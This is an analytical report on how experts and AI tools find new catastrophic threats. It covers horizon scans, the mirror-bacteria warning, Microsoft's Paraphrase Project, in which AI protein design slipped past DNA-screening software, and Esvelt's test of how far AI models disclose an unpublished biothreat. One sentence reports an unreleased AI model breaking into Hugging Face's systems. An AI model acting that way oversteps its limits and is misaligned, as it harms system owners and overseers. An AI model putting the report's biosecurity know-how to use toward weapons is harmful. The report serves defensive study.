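In the examples from conservation and Antarctic science, a funding body was ready to use the results. Wintle and colleagues deliberately left policymakers out of the 2017 scan and suggested involving them later. No comparable body is known to use the results of the bioengineering scans to decide which AI models to test. A developer could do so cheaply and invite some of the panel to explain how each issue might lead to harm. Recruiting the panel may be harder than paying for it, since Sutherland and Ockendon have particularly struggled to find people who understand a wide range of new technologies.

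### Novelists and imagined attackers

Some defence organisations start by asking what an attacker might do. In 2020 France's defence ministry set up the Red Team, a group of about ten science-fiction writers, illustrators and designers, to imagine threats between 2030 and 2060. Scientists and military staff advised them and worked on possible responses. In one published story, each community lives inside a digital bubble that shows it a different version of reality, and the army has to rescue people who cannot agree on what is happening. The ministry kept some of the scenarios secret. The project ended in 2023.

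Threatcasting, a method devised by the futurist Brian David Johnson, adds a planning stage. Experts first brief small groups on trends in technology and society. Each group then writes about a particular person who suffers a particular attack about ten years from now. From that story, the group works backwards to decide which warning signs to look for and how defenders could prevent the attack. Arizona State University has run such exercises with the US Army's Cyber Institute. Frisch and Peierls did something similar in 1940 when they suggested watching for German purchases of uranium, but they already had a mechanism that physicists could check.

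Stories can make officials take an unfamiliar danger seriously, and writers are less likely than specialists to dismiss an idea because it sounds odd. But nobody seems to have published a test of how often the Red Team or threatcasting identified something that ordinary planners had missed and that later happened.

There is some evidence that stories make people worse at ranking threats. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same break would follow. The second group gave a higher probability, although a break that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. Adding detail makes a scenario more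 convincing when it should make it seem less likely. It therefore seems best to use imaginative exercises to come up with possible threats, and to have other people assess those threats without being told the stories.

Fiction can also inspire a weapon's inventors instead of the people who would defend against it. H. G. Wells's 1914 novel interested Szilard in atomic energy, but it did not lead any government to prepare for atomic bombs.

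### The Paraphrase Project

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders against known dangerous sequences. In October 2023, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and their colleagues at Microsoft began to investigate whether AI protein-design tools could get around this software. Researchers can use these tools to change a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its function, much as a writer paraphrases a sentence, so the team called its work the Paraphrase Project.

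Working only on computers, the team generated more than 70,000 variants of known harmful proteins and found that the screening programs missed many of them. It told the US government and the software's makers in confidence, and worked with them on patches. After the patches, the programs caught on average 97 per cent of the variants judged most likely to still work. The results appeared in the journal *Science* in October 2025, two years after the work began, without the most sensitive data and methods. An independent biosecurity organisation holds that material and decides who may see how much of it.

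The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. But the team found a weakness, measured it and got it largely repaired before the public heard about it. No horizon scan has done this, though scans had come fairly close to the idea. In 2017 Wintle and colleagues warned that lists based on the names of organisms would become less useful as scientists learned to modify them, and that biological function was a better guide to risk. They expected this to matter in more than ten years, but it took about six.

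The project succeeded partly because its question was narrow. The proteins were already on lists, the software gave a clear yes or no, and a small number of companies could fix the problem. Experts assessing a new class of weapon might have none of these advantages. If a researcher had worked out how to build a nuclear bomb in 1938, there would have been no software to patch and no obvious company to warn.

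### Searching with AI agents

Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos think human experts are becoming poor judges of what an enemy could discover. For decades, American scientists could judge what other countries might invent by what they could do themselves, because everyone relied on the same science and faced similar limits on talent and time. AI systems may explore routes that no person has considered, and a rival could make an enormous number of attempts. The researchers therefore want the United States to run AI agents on a similar scale and see what they find.

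This would be a stronger test of the first kind of usefulness than any panel of experts. It would also produce more ideas than anyone could judge, except in fields such as codebreaking where a computer can check the answers. A panel would need about 167 hours to discuss a thousand ideas at the 2020 scan's rate of ten minutes each, before any experiments. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the government had little ability to use the most powerful models for many defence needs, because it lacked the computing infrastructure and bought technology too slowly.

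Two separate searches would be more informative than one. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. In the same way, suppose one team of agents finds 12 credible threats and another finds 10, of which 4 are on both lists:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30

The teams have found 18 different threats between them, so about 12 remain. If 8 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 15 and only one would be missing. But the formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every threat is equally easy to find. Two teams using copies of the same model would tend to find the same threats, which would make the estimate far too low. The teams would need different models, and preferably different people to direct them.

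Agents that search for possible attacks could also carry one out, as an unreleased OpenAI model did when it broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The agents would need strong isolation, particularly if their search covered cyberattacks.

### When finding a threat makes it worse

A successful search produces an information hazard. Bostrom, who named the problem in 2011, pointed out that a general idea can be dangerous without technical detail, and that merely drawing attention to a known idea can also be dangerous. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, a leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that his group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

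Governments can create threats more directly. Wintle and colleagues describe a "spiral" in which a country investigates what its enemies might do with engineered organisms, develops those abilities in the process, and so gives its enemies a reason to do the same. China or Russia could see a large American search for new weapons, even a purely defensive one, as a weapons programme.

Whether a search is worth this risk depends on how much damage its findings help defenders prevent. Suppose a government's search finds a weapon, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the finding leaks and someone uses it. If an enemy had a 30 per cent chance of finding and using the weapon anyway, the search raises the chance that somebody uses it from 30 to 37 per cent. The search still reduces the expected damage if advance warning lets defenders prevent more than about 19 per cent of the damage from an attack.

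| Chance that an enemy finds the weapon anyway | Chance after the search | Damage that defenders must prevent to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5% | 66% |
| 30% | 37% | 19% |
| 80% | 82% | 2% |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate why the Paraphrase Project was worth the risk. Protein-design tools were widely available, so someone else would probably have noticed the weakness, and a patch could stop most of the harm. The case for searching is weakest when a weapon is obscure and has no defence, but searchers can't know in advance which kind they will find. They could reduce the risk by starting with areas where a defence seems feasible and agreeing beforehand who will see the results.

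A dangerous discovery may be published even if most researchers would withhold it. If 20 groups independently discover the same danger and each has a 5 per cent chance of deciding to publish it, the chance that at least one will is 64 per cent. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse, and suggest that people in this position should give weight to what the others would decide.

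But secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. Physicists objected to the hafnium claim within weeks because Collins had published it. If the result had come from a classified AI search, far fewer people could have pointed out that it contradicted nuclear theory, and the Pentagon might have spent much more on it. Secrecy can also stop a correct warning from reaching the people who need it, as in 1941, when the chairman of the American uranium committee did not show the British report to his colleagues.

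One compromise would be a panel like JASON, the group of independent scientists, trusted with US government secrets, that reviewed the hafnium bomb. The panel could examine the most serious results of a search and decide which companies or agencies to tell. It would still be a small group chosen by the government whose programme it was reviewing, and the government might not follow its advice. In the hafnium case, the Pentagon's research agency went ahead despite JASON's advice.

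## How was the danger of mirror bacteria recognised, and how sure is it?

No laboratory can make a mirror bacterium yet, and *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that none ever should. The 38 authors, some of whom had hoped to create mirror organisms themselves, published the article in *Science* that December, alongside a 299-page technical report. Their warning is probably the best recent example of scientists describing a new kind of biological danger years before anyone could create it, but they and other specialists still disagree about how great the danger is.

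### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

A left hand has the same parts as a right hand, but no amount of turning makes one match the other. Chemists call a molecule chiral if it differs from its mirror image in this way. Many of the molecules of life are chiral, and living things almost always use only one version of each. Their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids and their DNA of right-handed building blocks. Nobody knows why life uses these versions. A few important molecules, such as the amino acid glycine, have no handedness because they are identical to their mirror images.

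Molecules in a cell work by fitting together. If every molecule in a bacterium were reversed, they would still fit one another, so the cell should work as well as an ordinary one. But its molecules would fit badly with those of all other living things, like a left-handed glove on a right hand.

Adamala and colleagues explain that evolution could not have produced mirror bacteria from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have had to reverse all of a cell's molecules at once. The long survival of life on Earth is therefore almost no evidence that mirror bacteria would be safe.

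### The argument of December 2024

The immune system usually detects and kills an ordinary bacterium that gets through the skin or gut of a healthy animal. Much of this detection relies on chiral molecules, which might not bind to a mirror cell. Experiments also show that the body's enzymes struggle to cut mirror proteins into the fragments that help trigger antibody production. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect many species of animal and plant without any of the adaptations that disease-causing bacteria have evolved.

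Outside the body, viruses and single-celled predators kill bacteria in huge numbers. The viruses could not infect a mirror cell, and many of the predators might be unable to digest one. Most of the antibiotics that other microbes produce would probably not work against it either.

A mirror bacterium would have less to eat because it could not use many chiral nutrients, but it could still live on achiral ones, which have no handedness. Many common bacteria grow well on achiral nutrients alone in the laboratory, and Adamala and colleagues think there are enough of these nutrients in a wide range of natural environments, including inside possible hosts.

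Slow growth could be enough, because a population grows whenever its cells divide faster than they die. If bacteria doubled only once a day, one cell would become about a billion in 30 days, provided nothing killed them and their food lasted.

The argument is mainly about bacteria. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and one of the 38 authors, told Marshall (*The story of mirror life*, 2025) that a mirror virus could not reproduce in ordinary cells and that mirror plants and animals would be far harder to make.

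Adamala and colleagues concluded that they "cannot rule out" that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause widespread lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including people. They gave no probability. Michael Kay, a biochemist and co-author, said there was not enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk, according to IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*.

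Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, and Marshall reports that combining several such controls could make an escape extremely unlikely. Adamala and colleagues think that evolution or human error could still defeat these controls, and that someone could deliberately remove them fairly easily. New medicines could protect some people and crops, but nobody could treat forests, soils and oceans.

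### A warning that nobody followed up

The basic idea had been public for more than thirty years. After chemists announced the first mirror-image protein in 1992, a group of scientists responded in *Science* that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life". They urged "the synthesisers of life" to consider this in detail before starting (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). In 2010 *Wired* magazine told a much wider audience that a mirror microbe able to live on sunlight could wipe out life as we know it.

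Few specialists took the danger seriously. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, says the argument was almost entirely theoretical twenty years ago. The 2017 horizon scan of bioengineering left out xenobiology, the field that includes mirror bacteria.

In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met near Washington to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. They were enthusiastic about mirror bacteria, which might help them learn how cells work and could produce long-lasting drugs. John Glass, who attended, recalls that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists were there. That year the foundation awarded $4 million to a group that hoped to design and build mirror cells, and public funders in China and Germany supported related work.

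Researchers in each field knew only part of what was needed to recognise the danger. Chemists did not know how close biologists were to building cells, and biologists did not know how large a mirror molecule chemists could now make. Most immunologists had never heard of the project, though they could have explained how molecular handedness affects infection.

Also in 2019, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy began to pay Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for research on biosecurity that included mirror life. Ornes traces this to a suggestion from someone in the funder's biosecurity group. Esvelt grew more worried as he read, and in February 2022 he described the problem to Relman over dinner, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman then consulted leading ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists, but none could reassure him. He says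 that "something about it was new to every person".

From late 2023 a larger group tried to refute the hypothesis that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. Most of the eventual authors were sceptical of the danger at first. Szostak assumed that only a highly evolved microbe could cause disease. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, thought that the body could make antibodies against any shape, so a mirror bacterium would pose no special danger. He changed his mind when he considered that immune cells have to detect an invader before the body makes antibodies in quantity. Kate Adamala, the first author of the *Science* article, had shared the 2019 grant and says she is embarrassed that she did not see the danger first.

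About 32 years therefore passed between a published warning and a thorough assessment. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) confirms that nobody had done such an assessment before, although scientists had discussed the risk informally for decades.

People who would have liked to refute the danger seriously tried and failed, which is good evidence that it is real. But experts who remained unconvinced are unlikely to have signed the article, so its 38 names do not show what share of specialists agreed. Later statements from international bodies add less evidence than they seem to, because they draw largely on the same article and report.

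### Would mirror bacteria lose the competition for food?

The most developed challenge comes from ecology. Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues used mathematical models to ask whether a few mirror cells could establish themselves among natural ones, in a 2026 preprint titled *Ecological constraints to mirror life*. The first abstract called widespread establishment "highly unlikely". A revised abstract from June says only that mirror life "might face severe limitations", though the revision keeps the claim that these limits apply across a broad range of conditions.

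One of the simplest models, in the preprint's supplement, shows what the dispute is about. In it, natural and mirror cells share one scarce nutrient, which returns to the environment when a cell dies. Each type of cell takes up the nutrient and multiplies at rate *α* and dies at rate *δ*, with the subscripts *n* for natural and *m* for mirror.

1. Natural cells multiply until the free nutrient falls to *δₙ*/*αₙ*, the level at which they die as fast as they divide.
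2. A few mirror cells arrive. At that level of nutrient they multiply at the rate *αₘ* × *δₙ*/*αₙ* and die at the rate *δₘ*.
3. Their numbers grow only if the first rate is higher than the second, which means:

*αₘ*/*αₙ* > *δₘ*/*δₙ*

A mirror cell that feeds half as well as a natural one can therefore spread only if it dies less than half as often. If both types die at the same rate, even a slight disadvantage in feeding stops mirror cells from spreading.

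In several models in the main text of *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, natural and mirror cells have the same death rate, and the mirror cells fail. Agashe, Binder and four colleagues (2026), in *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”*, object that this leaves out the central point of the 2024 warning, that mirror cells would escape many of the things that kill natural ones. Five of the six had signed that warning. The comment also points out that mirror cells can often invade when the models include a predator that eats only natural cells.

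Suppose viruses and predators that cannot harm mirror cells cause a share *h* of deaths among natural cells, and mirror cells die from other causes at the same rate as natural cells. The condition then becomes *αₘ*/*αₙ* > 1 − *h*. If *h* is 20 per cent, a mirror cell has to feed more than 80 per cent as well as its natural rival. If *h* is 80 per cent, it has to feed more than 20 per cent as well.

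Pla-Mauri and colleagues accept this trade-off in their supplement. Much of the remaining dispute is about which conditions are typical. Their main text treats strong predation as a special case, found mostly where an ecosystem is already damaged or predators are unusually dominant. Agashe and colleagues answer that predators, viruses and immune systems are often the main cause of bacterial death in surface waters, living soils and animal tissues. Their argument seems stronger, because a model in which handedness affects only food can't settle a question about predators. But they have not shown that mirror bacteria would win in most places, and they say the answer probably depends on the environment and the bacterium.

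The preprint further argues that if life of the opposite handedness could survive on Earth, one might expect to find some, and nobody has. Agashe and colleagues think this is weak evidence, since evolution had no way to produce mirror life from existing life. The preprint also argues that a rich ecosystem resists invaders. Agashe and colleagues agree that it can, but note that invasive species still take hold in the tropics.

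The models have influenced opinion anyway. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* introduced them by claiming that natural cells would outcompete mirror ones in the wild. That is true of some of the models, but not of those in which predators leave the mirror cells alone.

### What experiments could settle

Some also doubt the immune argument, pointing to glycans, carbohydrates that help the body tell its own cells from foreign ones. Glycans, including some in germs, already occur in both left-handed and right-handed forms, and the immune system can recognise both. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language article from KZ24.news, reports that British scientific advisers have noted that mirror bacteria's reversed structure might also hinder some ways of infecting ordinary cells.

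Nobody can safely make a mirror bacterium to find out how dangerous it is, but researchers can test parts of the argument with mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. For example, they could measure whether immune cells respond to pieces of a mirror cell wall. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, told Ireland that such a test should not be hard for anyone with a laboratory and some money. His group has drawn up a list of such questions and has so far used computer simulations, which suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria.

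Oddly, these experiments were still missing more than a year after the warning. If mirror molecules provoked a strong immune response, the case for danger would be considerably weaker, though the ecological worry would remain. A weak response would strengthen the case, but only a living infection could show whether the whole immune system would fail.

Other sceptics doubt that the danger deserves so much attention. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Ornes that mirror organisms were "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. He still wants more research, because so much is unknown. Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University told Marshall that mirror bacteria might simply die outside the laboratory, and that even well-funded states have struggled to make biological weapons work. Szostak himself thinks the first mirror bacterium would be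 "quite crippled", but that a team skilled enough to make it could probably make a hardier one.

Vogel's historical point applies better to a deliberate attack than to an accident. Past weapons makers had to keep a germ alive and deliver it to enough people, whereas the main fear about mirror bacteria is that they would spread by themselves. They would make a poor weapon if that fear is wrong, but if it is right, nobody could aim them. That would put off most states, but perhaps not a group that wanted to kill indiscriminately.

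### How far away is it, and would AI bring it closer?

Adamala and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away. Two of them put it at 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health in 2025, and Marshall puts it at 10 to 50. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimated cost of about half a billion dollars for creating it. James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a charity set up to study the risk, told 80,000 Hours that people's estimates run from $500 million to $1 billion. A state or a very rich company could pay that, but a small group could not.

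These figures are expert guesses about a project that nobody has attempted in full. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who makes mirror-image molecules, says that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". In early 2025 Markus Schmidt of Biofaction, an Austrian research company, likewise noted that no one had come close to making any cell from scratch. His argument is a little weaker now, because in 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported that they had assembled, from non-living components, a synthetic cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, written by scientists at the National University of Singapore, cautions that this cell is neither mirror life nor really alive.

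There is very little direct evidence of how AI affects the time needed to make mirror bacteria. The 2024 *Science* article does not mention AI. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a January 2026 essay that a sufficiently powerful model, more capable than any at the time, could shorten that time considerably. This is a forecast, and nobody appears to have measured the effect. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025) used mirror bacteria to test what AI models disclose, but such a test does not show how much faster a laboratory could make them.

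As a rough calculation, if half of the time went on laboratory work that AI could not speed up, even an AI that did the rest instantly would cut 10 to 30 years to between 5 and 15. Automated laboratories could shorten that further. But AI can't speed up a project that nobody is working on, and two of the 2024 authors wrote in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped.

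### The response by late 2026

Official bodies have reacted faster than they did to most of the dangers described so far. Ireland and The Straits Times report most of these steps:

| Body | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| UK Research and Innovation, a public funder | October 2025 | Adds mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse |
| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | By February 2026 | Recommends a precautionary global moratorium |
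| World Health Organization | February 2026 | Warns that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm |
| UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | March 2026 | Calls the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommends a global forum on governance |
| US government | July 2026 | Prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms |

Private funders such as the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation have also said they will not pay for research that leads to a mirror microbe. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, were conducting their own investigation that year. Scientists and officials met again in Singapore in September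 2026.

None of this is a binding worldwide ban. Rules about public funding do not cover all privately funded work. The Biological Weapons Convention might not stop a scientist from making a mirror bacterium out of curiosity, since the scientist could claim a peaceful purpose. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) found that few non-specialists had heard of mirror life.

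Hardly anyone now defends creating a mirror bacterium, because the benefits look small. Chemists can already make useful mirror molecules without one. The harder question is how much of the research leading up to a mirror bacterium to restrict. Adamala would stop before building mirror versions of the machinery cells use to make proteins. Zhu thinks that machinery could produce valuable medicines, and that making mirror molecules is still far from making mirror life.

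RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) argues that governments cannot wait for clear harms before regulating mirror life, as they often do with new technologies, because nobody may be able to contain the first viable organism or the knowledge of how to make more. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND's full report also expects few reliable warning signs before such an organism exists. RAND wants the United States to work openly with China and other scientific powers, partly because a secret programme, even a defensive one, could start a race.

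### Why scientists could specify this threat

Mirror bacteria had been identified as a possible threat in 1992, so the task for scientists in 2024 was to work out whether they were dangerous. This was possible because mirror bacteria differ from ordinary bacteria in one respect, the handedness of their molecules. Biologists know a great deal about what ordinary bacteria eat, what kills them and how bodies fight them. For each of these, the scientists could ask whether handedness matters, and they could often find at least part of the answer in existing experiments.

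Few unspecified threats could be assessed, as mirror bacteria were, by taking something known and changing one property. In 1937 nobody could have assessed the atomic bomb this way, because nuclear fission had not yet been discovered. The case of mirror bacteria is much closer to that of nerve agents, where a report published in 1932 went unheeded.

The mirror bacteria case also fits the argument about joining fields whose specialists never meet. The relevant knowledge had been published, but it was spread across journals of chemistry, cell biology, immunology and ecology. An AI system that had read all of them might have made the connection sooner, but people would still have needed years to check it.

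The checking depended on money from a funder that was looking for catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, paid for Esvelt's early work and later helped fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. One of the six people who replied to the ecological preprint works there. That interest could reasonably raise doubts about whether the funder favours findings of danger. But many of the authors had the opposite interest, since they were arguing against research they had hoped to do, and scientists who defend work on mirror molecules also have careers at stake. Money from a funder with no stake in the answer would be most useful for the missing immune experiments.

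Other funders were unlikely to pay for research into the danger. One public funder had asked for exciting projects and received a proposal to build mirror cells, but nobody in that process was responsible for asking what harm the cells could do outside the lab. The danger was investigated because of a single suggestion within one charity.

### One success and an unknown number of misses

The single case of mirror bacteria cannot support the conclusion that experts can find new threats in time if somebody pays them to look. If only one threat of this kind existed and experts had a 50 per cent chance of finding it, they would find one threat half the time. If ten existed and experts had a 10 per cent chance of finding each, they would find exactly one about 39 per cent of the time. Finding one threat therefore favours the first situation by only about 1.3 to 1, even though in the second situation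 experts would have missed nine others.

The warning about mirror bacteria may not even count as a success. If experiments show that the immune system copes well with mirror cells and that they starve in the wild, it will have been a false alarm, though fairly little would have been lost, because few people wanted the organism for anything else. Nobody knows how many other alarms the same method would raise.

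A funder could learn more about both kinds of error by studying old warnings that nobody pursued. The 1992 warning took up a few lines in a journal, and other journals must contain similar remarks. The funder could collect a sample, ask specialists from several fields to refute each one, and count how many they cannot refute. This would not cover threats that no one has ever mentioned, but it would give a first estimate of how many neglected warnings deserve to be taken seriously.

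## How can a model be tested on a threat that is still secret?

By late 2024 the scientists behind the mirror-bacteria warning had worked out why such organisms might be dangerous but had not yet published their argument, so no AI model could have had access to it. Before it was published, Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who had helped start the investigation, tested whether a model could reach the same conclusions. He reported the results in March 2025 in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*.

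### An exam with an unpublished answer key

Esvelt recruited twelve people with graduate training in biology who were broadly unaware of the danger. He gave them an hour to work out what would happen if someone released a mirror version of the common gut bacterium *E. coli*, which traits would help or hinder its growth, and whether evolution or engineering could overcome the obstacles. Ten, chosen at random, could use Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the web, and the other two could use only the web.

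He scored the answers out of 100, using a marking scheme based on the unpublished report. For comparison, he also scored the 2010 *Wired* article on mirror microbes, which anyone could have found online. Then he himself questioned Sonnet and a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, trying not to give anything away. After 15 minutes, he submitted each model's own summary.

| Source of the answer | Score out of 100 |
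|---|---|
| Ten biologists with Sonnet and the web | 28.5 on average |
| Two biologists with the web only | 43.5 on average |
| The 2010 article | 36 |
| Sonnet, questioned by Esvelt | 80 |
| Haiku, questioned by Esvelt | 5 |

The best of the ten biologists with Sonnet scored just under 40, barely above the old article's score. Sonnet's most common misleading claim was that mirror bacteria would starve, and the biologists largely accepted it. The web-only pair did better, but chance could explain that. Of the 66 possible pairs among the twelve people, three average at least 43.5.

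Esvelt got a much better answer from Sonnet by repeatedly asking it to give examples, extrapolate and reconsider. The same approach failed with Haiku, which kept answering that mirror bacteria could not survive anywhere. One reason it gave, that every laboratory growth medium contains chiral nutrients, is false.

### Four stages of disclosure

Esvelt suggests that models pass through four stages with any given threat:

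1. The model cannot reason correctly about the threat, even when an expert who knows about it asks the questions.
2. It can do so for that expert, but not for experts who are unaware of the threat.
3. It can do so for an expert who is unaware of the threat.
4. It can do so for someone with no relevant skill.

He puts Haiku at Stage 1 and Sonnet at Stage 2. A developer that knew the report was coming ran an even smaller pilot with another frontier model, which also seemed to fall short of Stage 3.

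Success at Stage 2 might give early warning of Stage 3 because an informed expert mainly steers the conversation. They know which answers to doubt and which tangents to ignore, and a more capable model may need less of this help. An informed expert can also pretend to be ignorant, so in principle they should do at least as well as an uninformed one. A model that fails with an informed expert is therefore unlikely to succeed with an uninformed one.

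This argument supports the order of the stages but doesn't show how much time separates them. Esvelt accepts that models could jump from Stage 1 to Stage 3 in a single generation, which would give a developer no warning. The models he tested are now old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with newer ones. Current models may already have reached Stage 3 for some threats.

The stages also obscure the effects of sample size and the number of users. If all ten attempts in a test fail, the result is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a model that would help up to about a quarter of such biologists. Even a model that helped only one biologist in a thousand would produce about ten successes if ten thousand biologists used it.

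### Hints, grading and a single threat

Esvelt knew which answers would earn points, so his questions may have contained hints. If an expert challenges a model's claim about food but not its claim about viruses, the challenge itself hints at where the mistake is. Esvelt tried to avoid this by asking for reappraisals whether or not the model was right, but he cannot be sure that he succeeded or that both models got equal help. To check, someone who did not know the answer could ask the model a fixed list of neutral follow-up questions. If the score stayed near 80, hints would be an unlikely explanation.

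The questions also named mirror *E. coli*, which gave every participant and model a very large hint. Someone looking for a new weapon would first have to think of mirror bacteria. The experiment therefore tested whether a model could recognise the danger of a named organism, which is easier than coming up with the idea.

Sonnet also graded the answers, with one copy extracting the relevant phrases from each and five others scoring them. Their scores for the same answer differed by as much as 15 points, the same as the gap between the two groups of biologists. One grader awarded 5 of the 31 points for infection to an answer stating that mirror bacteria could not cause infection, though the marking scheme called for a deduction. Sonnet may also have given a higher score to a summary in its own style. Errors of this size cannot explain the difference between scores of 80 and 5, but they are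 a good reason to have people check the grades.

The marking scheme treats the report's conclusions as correct, although ecologists have since disputed some of them. A model that raised a sound objection could have lost points for it.

The results may not carry over to other threats. Understanding the danger of mirror bacteria requires combining several fields of biology, while another threat might depend on one insight in chemistry. A model could be at Stage 1 for one threat and Stage 3 for the other.

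### Prompters and spotters

For wider use, Esvelt first suggests that developers invite leading biologists with private concerns to question new models in a secure environment certified by a trusted third party. But few people have this knowledge, and they would have to repeat the work for every new model.

His more scalable design uses two kinds of AI system. "Prompters" hold a very large number of conversations with the new model, exploring many ways someone might misuse it. "Spotters" then read the transcripts. A biologist trains each spotter to recognise one threat that they know about privately. If a spotter finds a match, it alerts the biologist, who works out which stage the model has reached. The developer can then add safeguards to that model or its successors.

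This approach would let biologists contribute secrets without telling one another, and perhaps without telling the developer. It would help with threats known to a few people who cannot or will not tell others.

Anthropic has already run a search on this scale for known dangers. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the company discovered its filters for biological weapons had been off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check the 133 million affected conversations. Sonnet flagged 1,197, and staff read 62 of those closely and found no clear malicious use. The search shows that AI can check a very large number of transcripts, but not how many dangerous ones it misses.

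False alarms would be harder to handle with a secret threat, because only the biologist who trained the spotter could judge them. If prompters produced a million transcripts and the spotter wrongly flagged one in a thousand, the biologist would have to read a thousand of them. At five minutes each, that would take more than 80 hours for every new model.

The prompters also do not know the secrets, so they are more like very patient uninformed users than like Esvelt. They might therefore detect a threat only near Stage 3, when there is less time to act. A biologist could tell them the secret so that they could detect the threat earlier, but more systems would then contain the secret.

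Security is the most serious problem. Each spotter contains a dangerous secret, and anyone who stole the spotter could test guesses on it until a guess set off the alarm. A transcript that correctly triggers the alarm is also an information hazard, since it includes at least part of the threat. Even the alarm would show the developer's staff where to look for it.

Anthropic's lapse suggests these worries are realistic. The internal setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging on platforms used by about 50,000 contractors, and the company did not notice until April 2026. A biologist might reasonably decide that training a spotter is riskier than staying silent. An independent organisation could hold the spotters and transcripts, as one does with the sensitive data from Microsoft's Paraphrase Project, but it would become an obvious target.

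### How publication uses up a test

Esvelt had only 51 days to test Sonnet before the report on mirror bacteria came out, because the version he used dates from 22 October 2024. Models trained after the report's publication may have it in their training data, so a correct answer could simply reproduce what the report said. Ruling this out in a repeat of the test with a 2026 model would require a different threat that is still secret.

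Part of the secret was already public in 2024. Esvelt thinks Sonnet's training on the *Wired* article may explain why most participants recognised that predators would have trouble with mirror bacteria.

Testers therefore have a reason to delay publication, and delay could do more harm than good. Funders and governments began to restrict mirror-bacteria research within about a year of the public warning. Keeping the warning secret to preserve a test would have delayed that response. The best candidates for secret tests are threats that experts would withhold anyway, because publishing them would help attackers more than defenders.

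### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

Developers often deliberately use known agents to test for weapons risk. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial that tested whether the company's model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a known virus better than a rival model did. Because the route was already known, the trial did not require new biological research. Because the trial had few participants and one large outlier, Reflection concluded only that neither model gave novices material help.

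Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns well-funded teams that could use a model in place of a world-leading specialist. Since 26 May 2026, it has applied to models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic considers the whole process, from designing an agent to using it, and its baseline is a team with only the best AI models of 2023.

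Anthropic said the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". iXBT calls the change a loosening, because the threshold previously covered models that significantly help attackers. Weeks later, in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a system card that also covers Mythos 5, concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but did not cross the threshold. If iXBT describes the old wording correctly, the same finding might well have put Mythos 5 over the previous threshold. The new wording could also miss a model that makes an existing weapons programme much faster without replacing its experts.

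In several assessments in 2026, Anthropic concluded that its models did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but its confidence fell. It called the verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than those on earlier models. In July it again found that a model, Claude Opus 5, could help with known weapons but did not cross the threshold for novel ones. According to Webull, a trading platform that carries financial news, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk from novel weapons as low but stressed substantial uncertainty. Anthropic later concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold either.

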